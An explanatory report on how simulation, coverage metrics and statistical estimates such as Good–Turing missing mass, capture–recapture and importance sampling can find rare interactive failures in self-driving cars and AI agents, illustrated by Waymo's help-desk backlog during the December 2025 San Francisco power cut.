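# Can simulation generate the rare interactive situations that agent evaluations miss?

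## What makes a rare interactive situation different from a rare object

Developers of self-driving cars and of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks through software tools) do much of their testing in simulation, because waiting for rare events in real use is slow and sometimes dangerous. A simulator can put an elephant on the road or a wrong price in a shop's database as often as engineers want. But many failures arise from how several parties respond to one another, even when each party is ordinary, and it is less clear that simulation can produce those failures.

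A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows the difference. Nearly a third of the city lost electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had already prepared its driverless taxis there to treat dark lights as four-way stops. The company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In uncertain cases, however, a car may send a request for a human at Waymo to confirm that it can go, and that day a great many cars sent requests at about the same time. The backlog delayed the answers, and waiting cars added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

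Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that some signals were out from noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first hours. At about 5 PM the requests rose well above their usual volume, and at about 5:55 PM the company suspended its service. Of the 829 cars that drove in the affected area at some point, an unstated number made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so nobody outside the company can tell how many the backlog caused. The city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, reports that the disruption delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes.

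The mechanism is the same as in any queue. In an invented example, ten people who need 30 seconds for each request can clear 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, the cars hardly wait. At 25, the queue grows by five every minute, and after half an hour it holds 150 cars, the last of which will wait seven and a half minutes. The individual cars are the same in both cases. (For the real scale, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000.) The example fits Waymo's remark that its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggested that such a jam may be hard to undo for a company that treats each car as independent.

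"This is not an edge case," Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the US road safety regulator, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), because California loses power all the time. She is right that power cuts are common, but it was unusual for so many cars to need an answer from the help desk at once. A test of one car at one dark traffic light would have missed this, however often engineers ran it. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He is probably right, which means engineers needed to test the fleet together with its help desk. A load test of the help desk that assumed a power cut across a third of the city might well have been enough, without a sophisticated simulator.

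Waymo's later remedy addresses the same link. At a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director said that the company can now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights don't need to ask (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo's cars have also surprised the company and the city by meeting one another elsewhere. They honked at each other in Waymo's own parking lot, according to CBS News, and jammed the Presidio after the fireworks of 4 July 2026 (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*).

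### Objects, events and responses

The *tested system* is the car or agent whose behaviour the evaluators want to judge. A *simulated counterpart* is any other party that the simulator controls, such as a driver, a pedestrian, a customer or another AI agent. A *static rare element* is an unusual object, kind of weather or road condition that does not respond to the tested system, such as the dark traffic light, or the elephant if it only stands still. A *rare interactive situation* is an unusual course of events that depends on two or more parties responding to one another.

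Researchers working on computer vision for self-driving cars make a similar distinction. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) ranks unusual cases by how hard they are to detect, from a few odd pixels, through single strange objects, up to "scenario-level" cases that only show over a series of images. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) lists an unknown object on the road as an object-level case and a pedestrian who suddenly runs in front of the car as a scenario-level case. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines a "collective anomaly" as familiar things appearing in an unfamiliar number in a single image.

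These rankings, however, sort cases by what a camera can see, so they draw the line between rare objects and rare interactive situations slightly differently. The case of the running pedestrian unfolds over time, but a simulator can move her along a fixed path at a fixed speed whatever the car does, which makes her hardly more interactive than a rolling ball. The situation becomes interactive when she and the car respond to each other. For example, she hesitates because the car brakes, and the car starts again because she hesitated, but by then she has decided to go.

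### What a test fixes in advance

A *scenario* is a starting scene together with what the parties then do over time. The usage comes from road safety. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard ISO 21448, in which a scene is a snapshot and a scenario links a sequence of scenes. Engineers can specify a scenario by prescribing every movement of every party. They can also, as *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) points out, give only the first scene and tell all the actors to pursue their own goals. The engineers then don't decide beforehand who will yield to whom, so the outcome can surprise them.

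In *log replay*, the other parties repeat movements from a recording of real traffic, whatever the tested system does. Suppose a recorded car pulled away promptly from a junction and a van followed it. If the tested car, in its place, waits one second longer, the replayed van drives into the back of it, which hardly any real driver would do. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, met this problem when they built nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. Their simulation quickly diverged from the recording once the tested car chose differently. They therefore also offered simulated cars that follow the middle of the lane and adjust their speed to whatever is ahead, which reduced the false collisions. They still replayed pedestrians and cyclists, whose behaviour they called "often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

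In *closed-loop simulation* the tested system's actions change what happens next. A test can be closed-loop for the tested car, which sees the world from wherever it has driven, while all other road users follow a recording, as in *DriveE2E* (2025). *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its model among cars that react but tests it among cars that do not, because otherwise the score would also depend on the quality of the simulated cars around it. This makes sense for ranking two models, but it is a serious limitation for finding out how a car fails among others, because the other cars cannot react in ways that contribute to the failure.

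Tests of language-model agents usually fix even more: the task, the behaviour of the other parties and the order of events. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, describe earlier customer-service tests in which the simulated customer could only supply information and careful instructions left a single path to the solution. Their own benchmark gives the customer a simulated phone to operate, so the agent has to talk the customer through steps such as switching off airplane mode. The interaction is still limited, because only one side acts at a time and the customer uses the phone only in response to the agent's requests. Even so, single-try success fell by around 20% when models from early 2025 had to guide a customer instead of operating all the controls themselves. The technical problem was the same in both cases, so the drop came from involving a second party.

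As for the order of events, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) observe in *Gaia2* that in most agent benchmarks the environment changes only when the agent acts. In *Gaia2*, time passes while the model is thinking, and other events can occur. For example, a friend who was going to view a flat with the user writes to suggest another one. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) also lets tasks change while the agent works on them, and *DynaWeave* (2026) automatically derives such mid-task events from older, static tasks.

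This is progress, though much of it replaces a rare object with a rare event. Human annotators wrote Gaia2's events in advance. A message that arrives at minute three tests whether the agent can change its plan, but not what happens when the agent's answer annoys the friend and she changes her own plan.

### Counting scenes and counting sequences

A small calculation gives a feeling for the sizes involved. Take 200 unusual objects, 20 positions on the road and 10 states of the weather:

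200 × 20 × 10 = 40,000 scenes.

Now take three parties, each of which chooses among five actions (carry on, speed up, brake, steer left, steer right) at six successive moments. That makes 18 choices with five options each:

5^18 = 3,814,697,265,625, or about 3.8 trillion sequences.

At a thousand simulations a second, running all the scenes takes 40 seconds and running all the sequences takes about 121 years. One more object adds 200 scenes, while one more party multiplies the number of sequences by 5^6, which is 15,625.

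This contrast depends partly on the choice of example. If each scene contains two unusual objects, the 40,000 become roughly 80 million, even without any interaction. The numbers grow so quickly because of combinations, and interaction always brings combinations because every party chooses again at every moment.

Nobody needs 3.8 trillion tests, because many of the sequences are impossible and many others are equivalent. A car that has already stopped, for example, cannot brake. Froger and colleagues account for equivalent sequences in their scoring by ignoring the order in which an agent completes independent goals. An agent can update a contact and book a cab in either order and get the same score.

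How much such pruning removes depends on the rule. Suppose each party carries on throughout, except that it may do one of four other things at one of the six moments. Each then has 1 + 6 × 4 = 25 possible courses, and three parties have 25³ = 15,625, which is fewer than the scenes with objects. But this rule also excludes the pair of drivers at a dark junction who both start, both brake, and both start again, because that takes more than one departure from the plan. If each party may depart twice, the count returns to about 18.6 million.

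Testing may still be feasible despite the large number, but someone has to select the interactions, and the selection rule determines which ones can appear at all. Barres and colleagues combined building blocks into 2,285 telephone problems and kept 114, balanced by the customer's aim and the number of faults to repair. On the road, speeds and distances vary continuously, so a single class of scenario usually contains infinitely many concrete ones. Putze and colleagues therefore describe a class by constraints and use a solver to find sequences that satisfy them. They also measure how far apart the resulting movements are, to avoid collecting many copies of the same manoeuvre.

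### Possibility, realism and frequency

People who claim that a simulator "covers" rare situations may mean quite different things. Three questions separate them:

1. Can the simulator produce the situation?
2. Does it produce it with realistic behaviour?
3. Does it produce it at a known frequency?

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the others. Whether a simulator can produce the San Francisco backlog depends on what the engineers put in it. A simulator with hundreds of cars and a limited pool of assistants can produce it, even with crude graphics, but one with a single car, a junction and an unlit traffic light cannot, because it has no queue.

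Realism is harder because a simulator needs some account of how people drive when the lights are out. Waymo listed erratic behaviour by other drivers among the possible causes of its stops that day. The usual rule-based cars are a weak substitute for real drivers. *nuPlan-R* (2025), which replaces them with cars that learned from data, argues that rule-based cars lack variety and miss the way people really interact. A simulated jam may clear too soon if the drivers are very orderly, or never clear if they are absurdly aggressive, and engineers would then spend their time on a failure that would not occur on real roads.

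Frequency is a separate matter, and test collections often don't specify it. Engineers commonly describe a family of scenarios by ranges, such as those for speeds and distances, and add probabilities only "where applicable", in the words of *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026). A range shows what may happen but not how often. The 114 telephone problems don't show frequency either, because they are balanced by design, so an agent's score on them doesn't predict the share of real calls it would resolve.

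Records of past power cuts would not be enough to estimate the chance of a backlog like the one in the blackout, because that chance also depends on how many robotaxis are on the road, how often they request help and how many people are available to respond. Waymo has since changed how its cars handle a regional outage, so even a good estimate from the week before the blackout would now be out of date.

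## Counting covered situations by category, combination and order

Engineers usually track what their tests contain by listing categories, or *bins*, and checking which ones the tests have reached. *Coverage* is the share of bins with at least one test in them. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing language-model agents, treats each tool as a bin, so if the tests trigger only three of an agent's ten tools, tool coverage is 0.30. One trivial call fills a tool's bin as well as a hundred varied calls would. Every bin also counts the same, however rare its situation is in real use, unless the engineers weight the bins by probability.

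### Bins for driving scenarios

A driving scenario needs more than one list. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, describe each simulated run along six dimensions: operating conditions (such as the weather), type of interaction, level of risk, behaviour, kind of failure, and validity, meaning whether the run is plausible enough to count as evidence. The coverage of a single dimension d is

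Cov_d = (bins of d that the runs filled) ÷ (all bins of d).

They treat selected pairs of dimensions, such as interaction and risk, in the same way:

Cov_pair = (pairs of bins that the runs filled) ÷ (all pairs of bins).

The overall score mixes the two:

Cov = α × Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) × Cov_pair.

The weights w_d add up to 1, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the single dimensions count relative to the pairs. In a hypothetical example, there are five types of interaction and four levels of risk, and the runs contain three of the types, all four levels and 7 of the 20 pairs. With equal weights, average coverage of the single dimensions is (0.6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.8, and coverage of the pairs is 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35. The score is then 0.575 if α is 0.5, and 0.755 if α is 0.9. Because the score depends on such choices, a coverage figure is hard to interpret without its bins and weights.

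Cui and colleagues designed these measures for world models, which are neural networks that generate a driving scene and continue it in response to the tested car. A world model doesn't always produce the scene that engineers request. For example, a prompt for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may yield a daytime scene with only vehicles. Cui and colleagues therefore keep separate counts of the bins that the engineers requested, the bins that occurred, and the bins with valid evidence. In a trial with the simulator DriveArena and two driving systems, 304 of 360 requests led to a complete run. Of the five-second runs, 174 of 180 were complete, but of the 7.5-second runs only 130 of 180 were. A higher failure rate in longer runs would be a problem for testing interactive situations, because people take time to respond to one another. But the evidence for this pattern is thin. On other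 routes the gap almost disappeared (38 of 40 against 36 of 40), and 15 of the 50 incomplete longer runs came from a single setting in which one driving system never responded.

### Combinations of fixed factors

Take ten factors (road type, weather, time of day and so on) with five values each. The number of full combinations is

5^10 = 9,765,625.

There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten factors, and each choice has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values:

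45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs.

Ten factors with five values each give 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values. A single test covers 45 of these pairs, one for every two factors, so engineers need at least 25 tests to cover them all, and in practice a few dozen. For triples of values, the count rises to 120 × 125 = 15,000, with a minimum of 125 tests.

There is some evidence that this large saving misses few failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies by the US standards institute from 1999 to 2004, in which one or two factors were enough to trigger most software failures and nearly all failures needed six or fewer. NIST concludes that testing pairs alone is not enough, but that tests of all four-way to six-way combinations come close to testing everything. Developers of self-driving cars, by contrast, mostly measure coverage factor by factor, or for combinations of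 two or three at most, according to Mühlenstädt and Bause's *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

Pairwise coverage works well for rare elements that stay the same throughout a run, such as fog or a cyclist's dark coat. If the car's camera fails when both are present, any test that includes the pair has a good chance of revealing the failure, whatever the other eight factors are.

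Counting combinations works poorly for responses because it ignores the order of events and whether one caused the other. Suppose one factor records whether the tested car brakes and another records whether a pedestrian hesitates. The same combination occurs if the pedestrian hesitates and the car then brakes out of caution, if the car brakes and the pedestrian hesitates because of it, or if the two events happen twenty seconds apart and are unrelated. After any one of these runs, engineers can mark the combination as covered and never see the other two.

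### Covering the order of events

Order matters even in simple systems. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2023) describes a file system with a fault that appears only when a program fills a file from the start and then tries to continue writing from the end. The paper's six tests cover every pair of values of four yes-or-no settings. They miss the fault when run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, but find it when tests 3 and 4 are swapped.

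Engineers can fix this by making each order a bin. Ten events that each happen once can occur in 3,628,800 orders, far too many to test. A weaker requirement is that each possible order of any three events appears in at least one test, with other events allowed in between. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered triples, and each test contains 120 of them, so at least six tests are necessary. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* lists a set of 14 tests that covers them all. Two tests are enough to cover every order of two events, if one reverses the other, and 72 are enough for four events.

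The number of tests also grows slowly with the number of events. In Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues' *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (2012), 42 tests cover every ordered triple of 80 events. The method grew out of testing a laptop system whose operators had to plug in several devices by hand. The tests exposed several errors that no order of two events could explain.

For interactive driving, however, sequence coverage has problems that these small numbers don't show. First, some orders are impossible. In the laptop case, six of the twelve generated tests were invalid because nobody can run a scan before opening the application, and the testers had to repair them. Second, each event occurs exactly once, whereas two drivers at a dark junction may start, brake and start again. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker allow repetition, but with the ten factors above this gives 1,125² = 1,265,625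 successions of two value pairs to cover. They also prove that running a complete pairwise test set twice in a row covers all of them, so the number of tests only doubles. Third, the order of events doesn't capture their timing. If engineers sort each gap between events into short, medium and long, the 720 ordered triples become 720 × 3 × 3 = 6,480.

The most serious drawback is that all these savings assume engineers can dictate what happens next. In closed-loop simulation, they can only choose a promising start and nudge the parties towards the order of events they want.

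*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) automates this nudging. The program takes a driving rule written in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "eventually" and "until", and works out the distinct ways the situation can arise. For example, if a car must be to the left of the tested car or behind it, and a car must later be in front, the possible starts include a car on the left only, one behind only, and both. The program places the cars accordingly, plans varied routes for them and runs the simulation. It reached more than twice the coverage of the best competing method on the finest measure, and matched that method's coverage with a sixth of the simulations. To keep the cars close together, it speeds up any simulated car that falls behind the tested one and slows down any that gets ahead. Few real drivers behave like that, so the higher coverage may come with some loss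 of realism.

For language-model agents, the corresponding events are calls to tools. *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (2025) counts how many pairs of calls occur consecutively. By this measure, tests that GPT-4.1 wrote from the tools' documentation covered less than randomly generated tests. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examines existing tests of the software around the model, at the points where the program branches on the model's output. The tests covered every outcome at half of the policy checks, but at only about 22% of the points that depend on context the agent has built up during its task. This may be because test writers find it easier to set up a single decision than a history of earlier steps.

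### Bins made of responses

Another approach defines the bins by how the tested cars respond. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) begins with a self-driving car that avoids a collision with a preprogrammed car. When the same software drives both cars, with the same starts and destinations, they collide. The paper's program, EVITA, searches for such cases by putting two to eight self-driving cars on one road.

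EVITA counts an interaction whenever a car changes its planned path and another car, a traffic light or a road sign is the likely cause. The type of interaction depends on where the end of the planned path moves: forward, backward, left, right or in one of the four diagonal directions. A finer grid also records how far it moves. The search imitates evolution. It starts from ten random scenarios, changes and recombines the cars' starting points, speeds and destinations and the timing of the traffic lights, and then prefers scenarios that

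- contain many interactions,
- contain a different mix of types from earlier scenarios, and
- need few cars.

The comparison program, DoppelTest, also evolves scenarios with several self-driving cars, but it directly rewards collisions and broken traffic rules. Cavaleri and colleagues ran both programs ten times in each setting, with equal computing budgets. With the research planner FrenetiX, on five suburban and highway maps, EVITA produced more interactions of more types, and more distinct kinds of collision on every map. With Baidu's Apollo, an industrial driving system, on a city block in Sunnyvale, it found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, against 30 collisions of 4 kinds for DoppelTest. (A kind is a combination of the point, speed and angle of impact.)

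Cavaleri and colleagues take this as confirmation that more diverse interactions lead to more diverse collisions. The highway and suburban results fit that view, but the city block results don't, since DoppelTest covered slightly more types of interaction there and still found far fewer kinds of collision. EVITA is clearly good at finding collisions, but it is less clear that its coverage of interaction types is the reason.

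The definition also doesn't count a car that should respond but never does, although that is an obvious way to crash. Nor does EVITA capture the order of responses. It compares scenarios by their totals for each type of response, so a swerve left followed by a swerve right counts the same as the reverse.

### What happens when coverage is the target

*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) shows what may happen when a simulator is told to maximise coverage. The study placed one to five simulated pedestrians on a straight two-lane road, 99 metres long, with a self-driving car approaching. Of the six kinds of pedestrian, some acted at random, some crossed when the car came near, and others learned by trial and error or planned ahead. Each group went through 500 tests. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian stepped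 in front of the car while it could still avoid hitting them.

With few pedestrians on the road, the random ones scored high on situation coverage, the number of different situations the tests produced. Franco-Vivo attributes this to their "random nature", since a pedestrian who wanders erratically gets into many different configurations. But only 19 of 500 tests (3.8%) with a single random pedestrian were interesting, compared with 80 of 500 (16%) with one that had learned by trial and error.

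This contrast arises partly because each test stopped as soon as it became interesting, which gave the more successful pedestrians less time to collect new situations. With five pedestrians, the learning and planning ones also led on situation coverage. The random ones still had by far the greatest variety of actions, but that isn't a good reason to prefer them.

Cui and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. They started with 1,219 events from a traffic simulator, of which 690 were artefacts, such as a car making an emergency stop because of a broken link in the map. They then compared rules for picking 100 events as test evidence:

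| Rule for picking | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.236 | 15 | 55 |
| Highest coverage | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov's mixed rule | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

Picking for coverage was hardly better than picking at random, even when measured by coverage, and more than half of what it picked was useless. In a second pool, which the researchers built to resemble a world model's output, it found fewer valid failures than random picking (47 against 71). Picking for risk alone finds many failures, but only in a narrow range of situations. Adversarial generators, which search directly for crashes, can have the same problem.

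The mixed rule rewards coverage, risk and realism and penalises artefacts and repetition, which seems a sensible compromise. Its perfect record on artefacts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the penalty uses the same validity judgements that are later used to score the result. Those judgements are also unevenly reliable. In an audit of 141 cases, the labels agreed exactly only 41% of the time, and agreement beyond chance was 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about which failures were duplicates, and the audit found no errors in distinguishing artefacts from other cases.

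So coverage is a poor target on its own, because a full bin is of little use until someone has checked that the situations in it could happen on a road. Empty bins are still useful because they show engineers where they haven't looked.

### Cheap labels and their errors

All of these counts require someone to sort the runs into bins. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, estimate that a human annotator needs 10 to 15 minutes per scene. At that rate, annotating their 90,000 recorded scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long, would take at least 15,000 hours.

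They used a chain of models instead. A mostly automatic annotation system designed by experts labelled 10,000 scenes for 68 types of traffic conflict. They trained a large vision-language model on most of these scenes, and it labelled the other 80,000. Finally, they trained SCOUT, a small model that reads data the car's perception software has already computed. The large model takes 69.4 seconds per scene and SCOUT takes 7.3, which cuts the time for all 90,000 scenes to about 180 hours.

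SCOUT performed slightly worse than the large model, with an F1 score of 0.80 compared with 0.84. F1 combines missed conflicts and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. SCOUT found 79% of the annotated conflicts, and 82% of the conflicts it reported matched the annotations. It did worst when a vehicle turned across or into another's path, finding 72% of those conflicts. The annotation system was mostly automatic, so SCOUT's agreement with people remains unknown.

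Error rates like these distort coverage, mostly in one direction, though they may be fine for estimating how common a conflict is. Suppose a type of conflict never occurs in 10,000 scenes, and the labelling model gives a false alarm in one scene out of a thousand. It will report about ten examples, and the empty bin will look covered. A bin with several real examples is much less likely to look empty. If three exist and the model finds each with a probability of 79%, it misses all three with a probability of 0.21³, or about 1%, provided the misses are independent. The model's labels therefore tend to hide the gaps that coverage is supposed to reveal. A person can correct this by checking only the bins with few examples, which takes about two hours for ten scenes.

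### Situations without a bin

Even with perfect labels, counting can reveal only the empty bins that are on the list. Engineers also have no accepted rule for when the list is long enough. The practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test driving systems, reported no established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. The review *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about agents.

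Software can add bins to the list. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) uses a language model to generate chains of calls to an agent's tools that a real user might set off, along with ways each chain could end badly. This can produce bins that no engineer would have written down, but the list then depends on what the model generates instead of what a person thinks of.

Recorded data offers a more independent check. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) measures what share of the moments in a recording, and what share of the relevant road users, belong to at least one defined scenario. Any that don't point to a missing bin. Mühlenstädt and Bause train a neural network to place similar traffic scenes close together, so a scene unlike any known type may stand out by its distance from the rest. They work mainly with single moments, although their method can be extended to several.

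Both checks depend on the situation having occurred in the data and on the data including the relevant variable. In the San Francisco power cut, that variable was the number of cars waiting for the help desk, which doesn't appear in a description of any one car's surroundings.

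## Estimating how much probability the tests leave out

Counting bins doesn't show how likely the missing situations are, but statistical methods can estimate their total probability. These estimates always depend on the *generator*, the program that produces the test scenarios.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then the probability that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so after n runs without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a thousand runs without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.3%.

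The 0.3% bound assumes that the runs are independent. If the thousand runs are ten starting scenes repeated a hundred times each, and the scene largely determines the outcome, the bound is closer to 30%.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when failures are rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a system that fails at a given rate with one that fails half as often. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the worse system is only 0.07 times as likely as the better one to get through 520 trials without a failure, so a clean record is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the worse system is 0.77 times as likely to do so, and a clean record is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

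Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. To measure a failure rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, engineers need about (1.645 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 30 failures. If each run fails with probability p, that takes about 30 ÷ p runs.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity causes a separate problem for machine learning, because critical events are so infrequent that most data contain hardly any information about them. A neural network learns by averaging many small corrections, one from each sample. If only one sample in a million is critical, the other 999,999 add noise but, on average, no correction. Liu and Feng prove that dropping those samples leaves the expected correction unchanged. If the noise is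 equally strong in critical and ordinary samples, dropping them also cuts the correction's variance at least a millionfold. It is hard to know which samples to keep. Keeping only crashes is not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing.

### The chance of meeting a new type

The rule of three concerns a failure that engineers can already recognise. They can also estimate the *missing mass*, the total probability of scenario types that have not yet appeared, by sorting the runs into types and counting the types that occurred exactly once.

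Let p_i be the probability that a single run produces type i. After n runs, that type is still missing with probability (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected missing mass is

E[M_n] = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.

In n + 1 runs, type i occurs exactly once with probability (n + 1) p_i (1 − p_i)^n. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types that occur once, which is therefore (n + 1) times the expected missing mass:

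E[types seen once in n + 1 runs] ÷ (n + 1) = E[M_n].

*Forking* (2026) uses the same identity to estimate how often a text continues with a word not yet seen in that context. In practice, engineers simply divide the number of types seen once by the number of runs. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If 60 scenario types occurred once in 10,000 runs, the missing mass is about

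60 ÷ 10,000 = 0.6%.

The estimate is slightly too high on average because it describes the missing mass one run earlier. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) confirmed this on invented populations of software bugs.

The estimate of 0.6% is probably about right, since random variation in the count of 60 types seen once shifts it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Worst-case bounds are much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but at 10,000 runs and 95% confidence it only limits the error to below about 5 points. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61 ÷ n for n runs, which corresponds to an error of 0.8 points here, still larger than the estimate itself.

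Engineers who check the estimate after every batch and stop as soon as it looks good tend to stop on a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is at least 10%. At the highest stake, each run without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.1, and each run with one cuts it to a tenth. If the chance is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so engineers may stop and reject the claim whenever that happens. At this stake, 32 runs in a row without a new kind of failure are enough. The real procedure spreads the money over many stakes and starting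 times, because early runs usually bring many new kinds of failure.

They tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of people working with coding agents. At most 1,033 sessions had failed, but the failures fell into 538 kinds, so many kinds rarely recurred. Certifying only that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. When a language model labelled most sessions, people had to check only 896, but the total number of sessions needed rose to 8,943.

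### Probability under the generator

The 0.6% in the example is probability under the generator, so a simulator with one car and one junction may well reach a missing mass of nearly zero without producing the San Francisco backlog. Software testers have the same problem. *STADS* (2018) applies Good–Turing to programs that feed random inputs to software, and its bound covers only errors that those inputs can trigger.

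If the generator puts a share d of the total probability in the wrong place, the missing mass in real use can be as high as the estimate plus d. With d = 5%, the estimate of 0.6% means that the missing mass could be as high as 5.6%. But nobody can calculate d from the simulated runs alone. Li and colleagues allow tests to sample tasks differently from real use, provided the ratio between the two probabilities is known and has an upper limit. Engineers can meet this condition when they oversample some tasks from a real log, but can hardly do so when they invent the tasks.

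The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide the types. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, sorted recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities, then into 44 combinations of activity and sensor tilt, and then into 78 by adding intensity of movement. The share of probability in poorly covered types rose each time. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples. In interactive driving, types can differ by the order and timing of responses, so almost every run can become its own type, and the missing mass then approaches 100%. With a very coarse list, it falls to zero. The estimate is therefore useful mainly for tracking one generator over time with a fixed list of types.

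*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) examines how many recordings are enough to catch every category above a given frequency. A category with frequency p has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3 ÷ p recordings. For 100 such categories to all appear with the same probability takes at most about 7.6 ÷ p recordings. If p is 0.03%, one category takes about 10,000 recordings, and all 100 take at most about 25,000.

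### Comparing what two generators find

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Quality engineers use the same method, called capture–recapture, with two inspectors, as long as they record which defects both found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) compares it with methods for when that record is missing. Capture–recapture also works with two generators.

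Suppose generator A finds 80 types of failure, generator B finds 60, and 40 types are on both lists. A has found 40 of B's 60, or two thirds. If A finds two thirds of everything, the total is

80 × 60 ÷ 40 = 120.

The two lists together contain 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 types, so about 20 are still missing.

This estimate assumes that B is no more likely to find the types A found than the types A missed, which is doubtful. If there are 80 more types that neither generator can produce, the lists stay the same and the estimate is still 120, although the true number is 200. Both generators are likely to miss the same types when they use the same traffic data or the same language model.

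The estimate can be too low even without blind spots, because some types are easier to find than others. Suppose that 40 of 200 types are so easy that both generators always find them. Of the 160 hard ones, A finds a quarter and B an eighth, independently. A then has 80 types and B has 60, as before, and they share about 45. The formula gives 107, little more than half of the true number. The estimate can also be too high. If one generator covers motorways and the other covers city junctions, they will share few types, and the formula will give a huge number of missing ones.

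When two reviewers find few of the same defects, an estimate of the total based on their overlap is nearly worthless. In *Context Engineering* (2026), one reviewer of an AI system's output found 12 defects and another found none. A corrected formula, which avoids dividing by zero, estimated the total at 12, the same number the first reviewer had found.

Capture–recapture counts types, not their probability, so the 20 missing types may together be common or very rare. Still, the check takes little effort. If a second generator, built by other people from other data, keeps finding failures that the first one missed, the first one's low missing mass is not reassuring.

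### Making rare events common and correcting for it

If dangerous situations are rare, engineers can produce them more often and then count each one for less. This is *importance sampling*. Let p(x) be the natural probability of a run x and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate over n runs is

(1 ÷ n) × Σ fail(x_i) × p(x_i) ÷ q(x_i),

where fail(x_i) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The ratio p ÷ q is the run's weight.

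In an invented example, another driver cuts in sharply in one natural run out of 10,000, and the engineers make it happen in one test run out of ten. Each test run with a sharp cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001. If the car crashes in 5 of 1,000 test runs, always after a cut-in, the estimated crash rate is 5 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or five in a million. It would take about a million natural runs to see five crashes.

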